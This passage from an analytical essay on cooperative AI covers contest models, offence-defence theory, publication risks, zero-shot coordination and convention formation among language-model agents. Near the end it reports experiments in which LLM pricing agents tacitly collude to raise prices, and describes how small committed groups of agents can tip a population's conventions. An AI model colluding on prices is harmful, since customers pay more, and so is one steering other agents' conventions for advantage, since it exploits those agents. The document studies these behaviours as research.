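The nuclear record is too short to show which side of this line the world is on. Dafoe and colleagues wrote 75 years after the Second World War. Even with a 1% risk of nuclear war in each of those years, the world would have had a 47% chance of avoiding one. Deterrence also works only if the target can retaliate, so it offers little protection against an anonymous blackmailer.

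### Contests between groups

So far each contestant has been a single party. When the contestants are groups, cooperative skill itself can increase the waste.

Suppose r is 1 and two groups of ten people compete for a prize of 100, which the winning group shares equally, so each winner gets 10. If people decide individually how much to contribute, each group spends only 2.5 in total, because each person bears the full cost of their contribution but gets a tenth of the benefit. If both groups learn to cooperate perfectly, each spends 25. Each group still wins half the time, but the total left for the 20 people after both groups' spending falls from 95 to 50.

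In this example, everyone becomes much better at cooperating and everyone is worse off. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that greater cooperation within one country can pose risks to its rivals. If the new skill also worked between groups, they could agree to split the prize and keep all 100. An increase in cooperative skill therefore needs to work between rival groups as well as being widely shared.

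Real groups seem to be quite good at cooperating to fight each other. In the experiment reported in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010), groups spent substantially more on the contest than individuals did, and more still when members could punish each other. Theory had predicted that neither group size nor the ability to punish fellow members would affect spending, and both groups and individuals spent more than it predicted.

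Better cooperation can still make a contest fairer. Suppose a ring of two people competes with 100 taxpayers for 100 units of public money. Each member of the ring stands to gain 50 units and each taxpayer only 1, so if neither side coordinates, the ring wins 98% of the time. If both sides coordinate perfectly, the taxpayers win half the time, but total spending on the contest rises from about 1 unit to 50, half the money at stake.

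### The evidence from evolution and history

Dafoe and colleagues point to the major transitions in evolution, in which single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms and individual animals to colonies. Human societies have followed a similar path from tribes to cities, states and global trade. Carmel (2023) estimates in *Human societal development* that the largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to billions over the last 12,000 years.

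The size of the largest society is weak evidence by itself, because the largest is by definition one of the successes and can grow enormously even if nothing favours growth. Suppose there are 1,000 societies of 100 people, and each is equally likely to double or halve in every century. After ten centuries, about one of them will have doubled every time and will have over 100,000 people, while the median society will still have 100.

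Better evidence comes from counting both increases and decreases in social complexity. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases appear to be more common, which suggests that something pushes societies towards greater complexity. It also describes many societies that shrank because they failed to develop new institutions, and some that went through several cycles of expansion and collapse.

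Parasites have been very successful too. According to *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines*, the switch from living freely to living as a parasite has probably happened more often than any other major change in way of life. It has happened over 100 times among red algae alone. *How Can We Understand the Genomic Basis of Nematode Parasitism?* counts at least 200 independent origins among animals and cites an argument that parasitism is the most common way of life. It attributes this success to hosts being rich resources that other organisms can exploit. If so, larger cooperative structures may give parasites more to eat. The biological record suggests only that cooperation can survive a great deal of exploitation, not that it wins out over it.

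A structure can also succeed without making the individuals in or near it better off. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that wealth inequality increased in most societies as people relied more on food production, political hierarchies became more prominent, and other changes took place. More complex societies have not clearly been kinder to outsiders either. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that indiscriminate violence in war rose or fell with social complexity.

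The trend's likely cause, competition between groups, makes the trend even harder to use as evidence about welfare. Dafoe and colleagues say such competition has plausibly driven all of the major transitions. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, describes work by Turchin and Gavrilets that treats warfare as the driver of hierarchical societies and very large empires. According to a related theory, repeated interaction and competition between groups do not reliably sustain cooperation separately, but together they produce strong cooperation within groups, even between people meeting for the first time. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) applies this theory to simulated societies of AI agents.

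If these accounts are right, history mainly shows that cooperation helps groups defeat other groups. The harm to the losers then has to be counted, and the largest societies may have grown through coercive skill as much as cooperative skill. The historical argument therefore gives little independent support to the claim that the benefits to insiders outweigh the harm to outsiders. The hypothesis could still be true, since people in large modern societies also gain a great deal from trade and peace.

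### When only some agents have the skill

The cancellation argument holds only if both sides improve. Suppose instead that only one party in a Tullock contest improves, so that each unit it spends has k times the effect of a unit the other party spends. If r is 1, the skilled party wins with probability k/(1 + k), and each party spends kV/(1 + k)². With a prize of V = 100 and k = 3, the skilled party wins 75% of the time and each party spends 18.75. The skilled party's average payoff rises from 25 to 56.25, and the other party's falls from 25 to 6.25.

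Total welfare rises from 50 to 62.5 in this example because both sides spend less when the contest is lopsided. A funder who looked only at the total would approve of a change that cuts the weaker party's payoff by three-quarters.

Once k exceeds 1 + √2, or about 2.4, the skilled party also no longer wants an equal settlement, because it expects more from the contest than the 50 it would get by splitting the prize. Corchón derives the same threshold for the mathematically equivalent case in which one party values the prize more than its opponent does. The parties could still agree on an unequal split, such as 70 to 30, if the weaker one accepted the smaller share.

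Several recent studies have examined unequal access to AI assistance. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents, in markets where the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent, with the same buyer and seller both times.

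The employees barely noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This is a problem for the hypothesis because people who don't know they have a worse agent have no reason to look for a better one, so the skill may spread slowly.

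Weaker agents also lose out in other experiments, though by varying amounts. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), sellers with weaker agents earned 9.5% less on average than in negotiations between two strong agents, while buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba and found very unequal splits, but joint losses of only 1.25 to 4.88 percentage points. Most of the harm from unequal skill there was therefore a transfer from one side to the other. It also concluded that a model's bargaining advantage depends on its opponent. This fits the cancellation argument, because an advantage over weaker opponents can disappear when everyone uses the same model.

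Unequal access might also make people less willing to cooperate. *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 484 people played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on the other. In some pairs, one player could ask an AI chatbot for advice, and both players knew this. The experiment found no significant difference in cooperation. But in the trust game, 82% of second players expected the first player to cooperate when nobody had AI, compared with 53% when only the first player had it.

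The study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 48% of first players without AI cooperated, compared with 28% of those with it. Each group had only about 50 first players, so a difference this large could still be due to chance. The chatbot was also a small model, Llama 3 8B, and people followed its advice only about two-thirds of the time.

### From cooperative skill in general to a single capability

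The hypothesis concerns cooperative skill as a whole, so it can be true even if some cooperative capabilities do harm. Suppose three capabilities would change total welfare by +10, +4 and −3. Developing all three raises welfare by 11, which fits the hypothesis, but developing only the first two raises it by 14, so a funder who can choose should leave out the third. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) reason similarly about AI safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and they want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities.

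The supporting arguments are also less reliable when applied to a single capability. Benefits to insiders may outweigh harm to outsiders across the whole economy, but a tool for keeping agreements secret could appeal mainly to people with something to hide. Coercive uses may cancel out for a skill that makes effort easier, but not for one that makes contests more decisive. Finally, the hypothesis is about large, widely shared gains, whereas a new capability usually benefits only a few developers and their customers at first.

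Dafoe and colleagues don't claim that the general argument shows each cooperative capability does more good than harm. If it did, their question about which capabilities favour cooperation over coercion would matter much less.

Scoring capabilities one at a time is difficult because the effect of one can depend on which others are present. Experiments usually find that people contribute more to a public good when an institution can punish those who don't. But Muthukrishna and colleagues found that when bribery was possible, giving leaders more power reduced contributions. Measures against corruption helped under some conditions but reduced contributions further when leaders were weak and the economic potential was poor.

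## What offence-defence theory offers as a model

Scholars of international relations have long tried to score military technologies similarly, by whether they make it easier to attack or to defend. They call this the offence-defence balance. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used it to explain why states that all want peace can still end up in arms races and wars. If we treat exploiters as attackers and cooperators as defenders, the theory offers a way to rate an AI capability by which of the two it helps more. It also suggests checking whether others can tell if an agent means to use the capability to exploit or to cooperate.

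### Jervis's two variables

The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except criminals.

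The dilemma's severity depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage if it is easier to destroy an opponent's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis puts this in terms of money by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on arms with 50 cents of its own. If one state adds $100 million of arms, its rival can restore its own security with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race ends after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the responses are $150 million and then $225 million, and they keep growing.

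The other variable is whether the weapons that protect a state also allow it to attack. If not, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, get some warning when a neighbour starts to arm for conquest, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | 1. Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | 2. A security dilemma, but states can often all be fairly safe |
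| **Others can tell them apart** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | 4. Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to the second world. Europe before 1914 resembled the first, largely because its leaders had seen Bismarck's quick victories and believed that attack had the advantage. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood this, they would have been in the fourth world.

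### Rating a capability

Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. For AI agents, the equivalent is how much an exploiter must spend to offset one unit of a cooperator's spending. The spending could be on computing power, data or developers' time. A value above 1 favours cooperators.

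The earlier recognition example shows what such a rating would look like. In that example, cooperators did better than exploiters only if they judged correctly more than two-thirds of the time. Suppose cooperators now spend d on detection, exploiters spend a on camouflage, and accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × d/(d + a). Accuracy is perfect if exploiters spend nothing and falls towards 0.5, the same as guessing, as they spend more. The payoffs below leave out this spending.

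| Accuracy | Cooperator's average payoff | Exploiter's average payoff | Exploiter spending needed per unit of cooperator spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Exploiters have to spend twice as much as cooperators to do as well as them, so detection has a rating of 2. But an exploiter who is content with an average of 0.15 needs to spend only a quarter as much as the cooperators, which gives a rating of 0.25. A rating therefore means little without a definition of success. Matching the cooperators' payoff is the natural definition for a funder who wants cooperators to spread through a population, but for a bank trying to prevent fraud, even 0.15 may be too much.

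Unlike the gap test, a cost ratio accounts for the resources each side has to spend. This matters when a capability works well but exploiters need few resources to defeat it.

### Whether others can tell what a skill is for

Suppose an agent notices that a possible partner has become much better at predicting other agents' behaviour. The partner may want to avoid being cheated, or it may be looking for victims. In the donation game, an agent that helps a fellow cooperator leaves both with 2, while an agent that helps an exploiter loses 1. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if the partner has more than a one-in-three chance of being a cooperator. If only 20% of the agents that acquire the skill are cooperators, an agent that helps one of them loses 0.4 on average. Honest agents that have spent resources to acquire the skill then lose partners because of it, and some may decide to go without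 the skill.

If the skill were visibly protective, this would not happen. A marketplace could also ban predatory skills without leaving its honest users defenceless.

As a rough guide, Jervis suggests that weapons that can't move, such as fortifications, are mostly defensive, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A filter that only screens the messages an agent receives is something like a fortification, because it does nothing to other agents. Knowing which arguments wear down a particular customer is more like a weapon that depends on surprise, especially if it stops working once the customer finds out.

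But the guidance has exceptions, because defences can also help attackers. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests, and Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its troops. A fraudster who can't be cheated can likewise concentrate on cheating others. Software adds another difficulty because its owner can often repurpose it without anyone noticing, whereas Jervis could assume that building an offensive army takes time and is hard to hide.

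### How the balance shifts with investment

A rating can also change as both sides spend more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a wall along a border. If the wall covers half the border, attackers can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points. Suppose there are 10 points, at most 1 unit of troops can fit at each, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

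If each side has 1 unit, the attacker sends all of it to a point where the defender has 0.1, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has 2 units, 1.2 gets through. But if each side has 5 units, nothing gets through, because the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop the 1 unit that the attacker can fit there.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. Attackers want "zero days", flaws they know about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender independently find A and D of them, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N zero days. The next table applies this formula to a system with 10 flaws, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average.

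| Defender's effort | Attacker's zero days if its effort is equal | Attacker effort needed for one zero day, per unit of defender effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.11 |

The last column is the cost ratio from the previous examples. It starts slightly in the defender's favour, drops to 0.40 and then recovers, although the technology does not change. If both sides put in 10 units of effort, the defender finds every flaw, leaving none for the attacker.

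This pattern appears when a well-defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, the attacker can exploit gaps until then, and a single gap gives the attacker some success. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each attacking missile faces one interceptor that works 80% of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100, so more missiles hit when both sides spend more.

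A contract between two agents is like software in that it has a limited number of loopholes, so as both sides get better at reading contracts, exploiters should gain first and cooperators later. Screening strangers is more like defending a ship against missiles. If a check misses one fraud in five, ten times as many attempts lead to ten times as many successful frauds, even if the defender checks every attempt. A funder might therefore expect exploiters to lose an initial advantage in contracting but keep one in screening.

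### Software flaws as a test

This kind of reasoning can be checked against what happens with automated tools for finding software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools as equivalent to more effort by both sides, so their model implies that the tools help attackers up to a point and defenders after that. They add that defenders might benefit sooner, because the two sides' automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. If both sides always found the same flaws, attackers would have no zero days. They conclude that the short-term effect is ambiguous, but that defenders would clearly win in the long run if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones appeared.

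In 2019, people were still finding flaws that automated tools missed. AI tools are much better now, and both attackers and defenders use them. But counting cyberattacks would be a poor test of the model, because AI also helps criminals write scam messages and exploit flaws that already have a patch. Neither involves a zero day, so attacks could increase even if zero days were getting scarcer.

A more informative measure would be the share of the flaws found by attackers that defenders also find. If the two sides search independently, this share is D/N, and with equal effort the attacker's zero days peak when it reaches one half. Better tools for everyone should help attackers below that point and defenders above it.

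Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely find the same flaws as defenders, and later work that supports his claim but doesn't settle it. On that evidence, software had not yet passed the peak, and attackers were still gaining. If the two sides find the same flaws more often today, that would suggest the balance has started to shift towards defenders, although it could also mean that everyone's tools find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

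Unlike a label such as "defensive", the model therefore gives a prediction that could be proved wrong. However, making that prediction requires knowing how far along the curve both sides are, which a rating of the tool alone doesn't show.

### Who benefits from publication

So far both sides have had access to the same tools. Researchers usually provide that access by publishing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It was written after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay pointed to computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find.

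Publication helps attackers only if they couldn't have found the knowledge themselves but can use it once they have it. Suppose that of 100 would-be fraudsters, 5 could work out a new method alone and 60 couldn't use it even after reading the paper. Publication then helps the other 35, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Publishing code as well as ideas brings less skilled fraudsters into the zone.

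The same questions apply to defenders, but defenders also need a solution to exist and to reach the people at risk. For software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI is often more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices, nor would they want to. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster scientific progress.

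Their analysis complicates the gap test, which assumes that everybody gets a published capability at once. A large company might adopt a new defence against manipulative agents within days, while a small shop or an individual never hears of it. Cooperative AI researchers could partly correct for this by releasing easy-to-use defensive tools and holding back whatever mainly helps exploiters.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse for publishing that another researcher would soon publish the same thing. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This reasoning weakens the argument that cooperative capabilities are emerging anyway, at least where they are being developed by other researchers who face the same choice.

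### Objections to the theory

Critics have argued that the offence-defence balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann think these critics exaggerate the difficulty. But researchers still have to choose a unit of cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that they can count money, military capability or lost welfare, and that welfare often matters most but is hard to measure. The choice could matter a great deal for AI agents, because an exploiter with stolen computing power might use as much of it as a cooperator does while paying almost nothing.

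The balance also depends on the situation and on how well people use their weapons. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but Jervis cites the view that French tanks could have stopped them if the French had concentrated their armoured reserves properly. Cogan and Panda conclude in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can help defend Taiwan, but only with cost-effective procurement, resilient production and suitable military doctrine. Ratings of AI capabilities would need to specify similar conditions. For example, a tool for reading contracts might protect buyers only when they have time to use it.

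Most weapons can be used for either offence or defence. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some cases were well to one side of the line, even if the line wasn't precise. Jervis largely agrees with Simon, and thinks it more useful to ask which use predominates than to look for purely defensive weapons. The same approach works for dual-use capabilities, as long as evaluators can tell which use predominates.

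A more damaging objection is that the balance may not predict what the theory is meant to explain. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons. It concluded that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on whether they go to war. The reviewer of Lieber's later book in Strategic Studies Quarterly (*War and the Engineers*) thought its case against technology as a driver of security policy mostly succeeded.

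This matters less to a funder of cooperative AI than to a scholar of war. The funder wants to know how attempts at exploitation turn out, and Lieber accepts that technology sometimes affects the outcome. But his finding is a reason not to expect a favourable rating to reduce the number of attempts, because exploiters may misjudge their chances or have reasons to try anyway.

### Where the comparison breaks down

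A defender in war succeeds if it keeps what it already has, but a cooperator must also gain from working with others. It can protect itself completely from exploiters by dealing with nobody, but it then earns 0 in the donation game.

Suppose half of a cooperator's partners are fellow cooperators, with whom it gains 2, and half are exploiters, to whom it loses 1. Its average payoff is 0.5. A skill that prevented all losses to exploiters would raise the average to 1. A skill that doubled the gains from working with other cooperators, but gave no protection against exploiters, would raise it to 1.5. Cooperators would be better off with the second skill, but on an offence-defence rating the first would get the highest score and the second would get zero.

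Applying the theory also requires knowing who is attacking and who is defending. States can do both, and Jervis notes that even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons, for example to win back lost territory. An AI agent can do both in a single conversation. A seller's agent might honestly reveal which delivery dates suit it, which helps both sides find a better deal, and then lie about having another buyer. If the same skill in modelling the buyer helps with both, spending on that skill can't be divided between attack and defence, so there is no ratio to calculate. Evaluators would first have to separate the uses, then compare what the skill adds to each.

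Finally, an agent can often choose its partners, which a state can't do with its neighbours. Being able to leave protects a cooperator without threatening anyone, as moving to a safer neighbourhood does in Jervis's example of life inside a country. Choosing partners also makes visibility more important than it is between states, because a cooperator that looks dangerous can lose its partners even if no one attacks it.

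## Finding conventions and coordinating

One party can exploit another only if it can gain at the other's expense. This is impossible in interactions where the parties only need to act alike and neither cares how. The skill of coordinating in such interactions is therefore the least disputed candidate for a capability to promote.

### Why there is nothing to exploit

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they block each other.

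| | Second robot keeps left | Second robot keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First robot keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. In each cell, the two robots get the same payoff, which puts the game at the common-interest end of a range that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work. The only difficulty is that there are two good outcomes and the robots have to pick the same one.

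Schelling's best-known example is of two friends who have lost each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. People often manage this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to both of them because of their shared background. If the same problem keeps coming up, they can settle on a convention. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) recounts that the philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as solutions to recurring coordination problems. A convention is arbitrary, because another would have worked as well, but once it exists nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it.

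A robot that signalled left and then went right would block itself as well as its partner. Threats don't work either, since one robot can harm the other only by blocking the corridor, and it has nothing to demand in return.

However, the skill doesn't strictly favour cooperators in this game. Cooperators and exploiters behave identically and earn the same, so the gap between their payoffs is zero with or without the skill. The case for promoting coordination is that it passes the welfare test and gives exploiters no advantage.

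### Learning to coordinate with strangers

The usual way to train game-playing agents is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. This works well in chess, but in coordination games the copies can settle on conventions that no one else knows.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match pays 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and score perfectly with their own copies. But a stranger trained in the same way has probably settled on a different lever, so two strangers match only one time in nine and average 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both chose the tenth lever, which they could do without agreeing beforehand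 because it is the only one that stands out.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together or talking first. Other-play trains agents for it by randomly relabelling whatever is interchangeable in the game. In one game, two agents score only if they choose the same lever. A match scores 1 on any of nine identical levers and 0.9 on a tenth. Relabelling shuffles the training partner's choice among the nine, so an agent that picks one of them averages 1/9. The tenth lever isn't affected, so the agent learns to choose it. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer whose agent will be paired with the first designer's agent can do no better than to use it too.

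They then tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 with agents from separate runs of the same training method. In one such pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took this to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the score with agents from separate runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when agents were also trained to predict which of their cards were playable. It hardly lowered scores with training partners.

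Other-play also helped agents coordinate with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points when playing with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

Other-play requires knowing which features of a game are interchangeable, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that this is computationally hard to work out. Another approach is to train agents with many different partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that agents trained this way often still do badly with new partners. Other-play also leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on when no option stands out. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tries to solve this last problem by letting agents see what their partners are attending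 to, much as people follow each other's gaze.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models might do better, because they have learned from human writing what people find natural. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which one player, Alice, sees a cat or a dog and the other, Bob, has to guess which. Both get 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

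The light is useful only if both players read it the same way. If the chance of that is p, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which beats the guaranteed 5 only when p is above 75%. Strangers with no convention have a 50% chance, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many leading models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, while acknowledging in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to do so. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog and described this as the natural convention. Coordination got worse when the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. Otherwise, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

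Greater general ability didn't reliably help. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the best strategy for strangers, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Giving both agents the same short text of general coordination principles did help. With it, pairs of different models consistently took the guaranteed 5. This is similar to other-play in that developers agree on a general approach to coordination problems and don't have to agree on a convention for each one.

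### How a population settles on a convention

Agents that meet repeatedly can build conventions from experience. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions and didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Populations of all four models tested settled on a common letter, three of them within 15 rounds.

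The populations also had preferences that their members didn't seem to have. With only two letters to choose from, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked each about half the time. But populations of these agents favoured M, because the agents responded asymmetrically to experience. After failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q in only 45%. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed this.

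The result can also depend on who meets whom. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents, using behaviour extracted from four language models. When GPT-4o agents chose between "tall" and "short", "tall" won almost every time if everyone could meet everyone, but "short" won at least 94% of the time if each agent had only four contacts. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

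### How a minority can overturn one

Flint Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, all the others switched. The share needed ranged from 2% of the population for one model and letter to 67% for another. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was 25%. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention in only 162 interactions.

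The share of agents needed to make a population switch conventions depends on which convention is replacing which. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair of conventions for which 3% of a population of DeepSeek agents could force a switch in one direction, while switching back took more than 63%. Attackers can sometimes get around a high threshold by moving the population to a third convention first, but fewer than 10% of the two-step routes took less total effort than switching directly.

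The threshold also depends on the committed agents' position in the network. In the most unequal network that Passaro and colleagues studied, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest. In a population of 10,000, this range runs from 300 to 3,500 agents.

In these experiments, every convention was worth the same number of points, so the majority lost only the points from failed matches during the change. When the parties prefer different conventions, a minority has more reason to attack and the majority has more to lose.

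| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both agents still want to match, but each gains 2 if they match on the option it prefers. Coordination is now a form of bargaining, in which an agent can get its preferred option by refusing to adapt.

Suppose three-quarters of a population prefer A, a quarter prefer B, and everyone uses A. The majority get 3 per meeting and the minority get 1, for an average of 2.5. If the minority now insist on B, they match only with each other, a quarter of the time, and average 0.75. They lose 0.25 per meeting while they hold out, but gain 2 per meeting if the others give in. They recover this loss if the new convention lasts an eighth as long as the holdout. Once everyone uses B, the population's average payoff is 1.5.

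The minority succeed because the others are good at coordinating. Agents that never adapted to their partners could not be moved in this way. A majority with something to lose might hold out longer than the agents in the experiments, so the measured thresholds may be too low for such cases. Flint and colleagues note that the same method can also move a population away from a harmful convention.

### Pricing agents and their customers

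Coordination can also harm people who take no part in it. Firms that sell similar products would all earn more if they all charged high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the others. To keep prices high, the firms need a way to deter undercutting as well as a convention about what to charge. They could settle on many different prices, and if they can't talk, they have to find a common one by watching each other.

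Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to collude. They had two sellers set prices using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period. On a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopolist controlling both firms, the algorithms reached 70–90%. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the original level.

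This learning was very slow, taking 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, which was one reason not to worry. Language models are much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the same kind of market but ran it for only 300 periods. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding. Agents could see recent prices but not communicate with their rivals. GPT-4 agents still priced well above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent charged substantially more, which suggests that concern about price wars was part of the cause of the high prices.

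Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Profits averaged 27.19 per firm, or 43% on Calvano and colleagues' scale. GPT-5.2 therefore raised profits less than the Q-learning algorithms did, but customers still paid 22% more than they would have under competition.

These experiments mostly paired identical agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to care about future profits.

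| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

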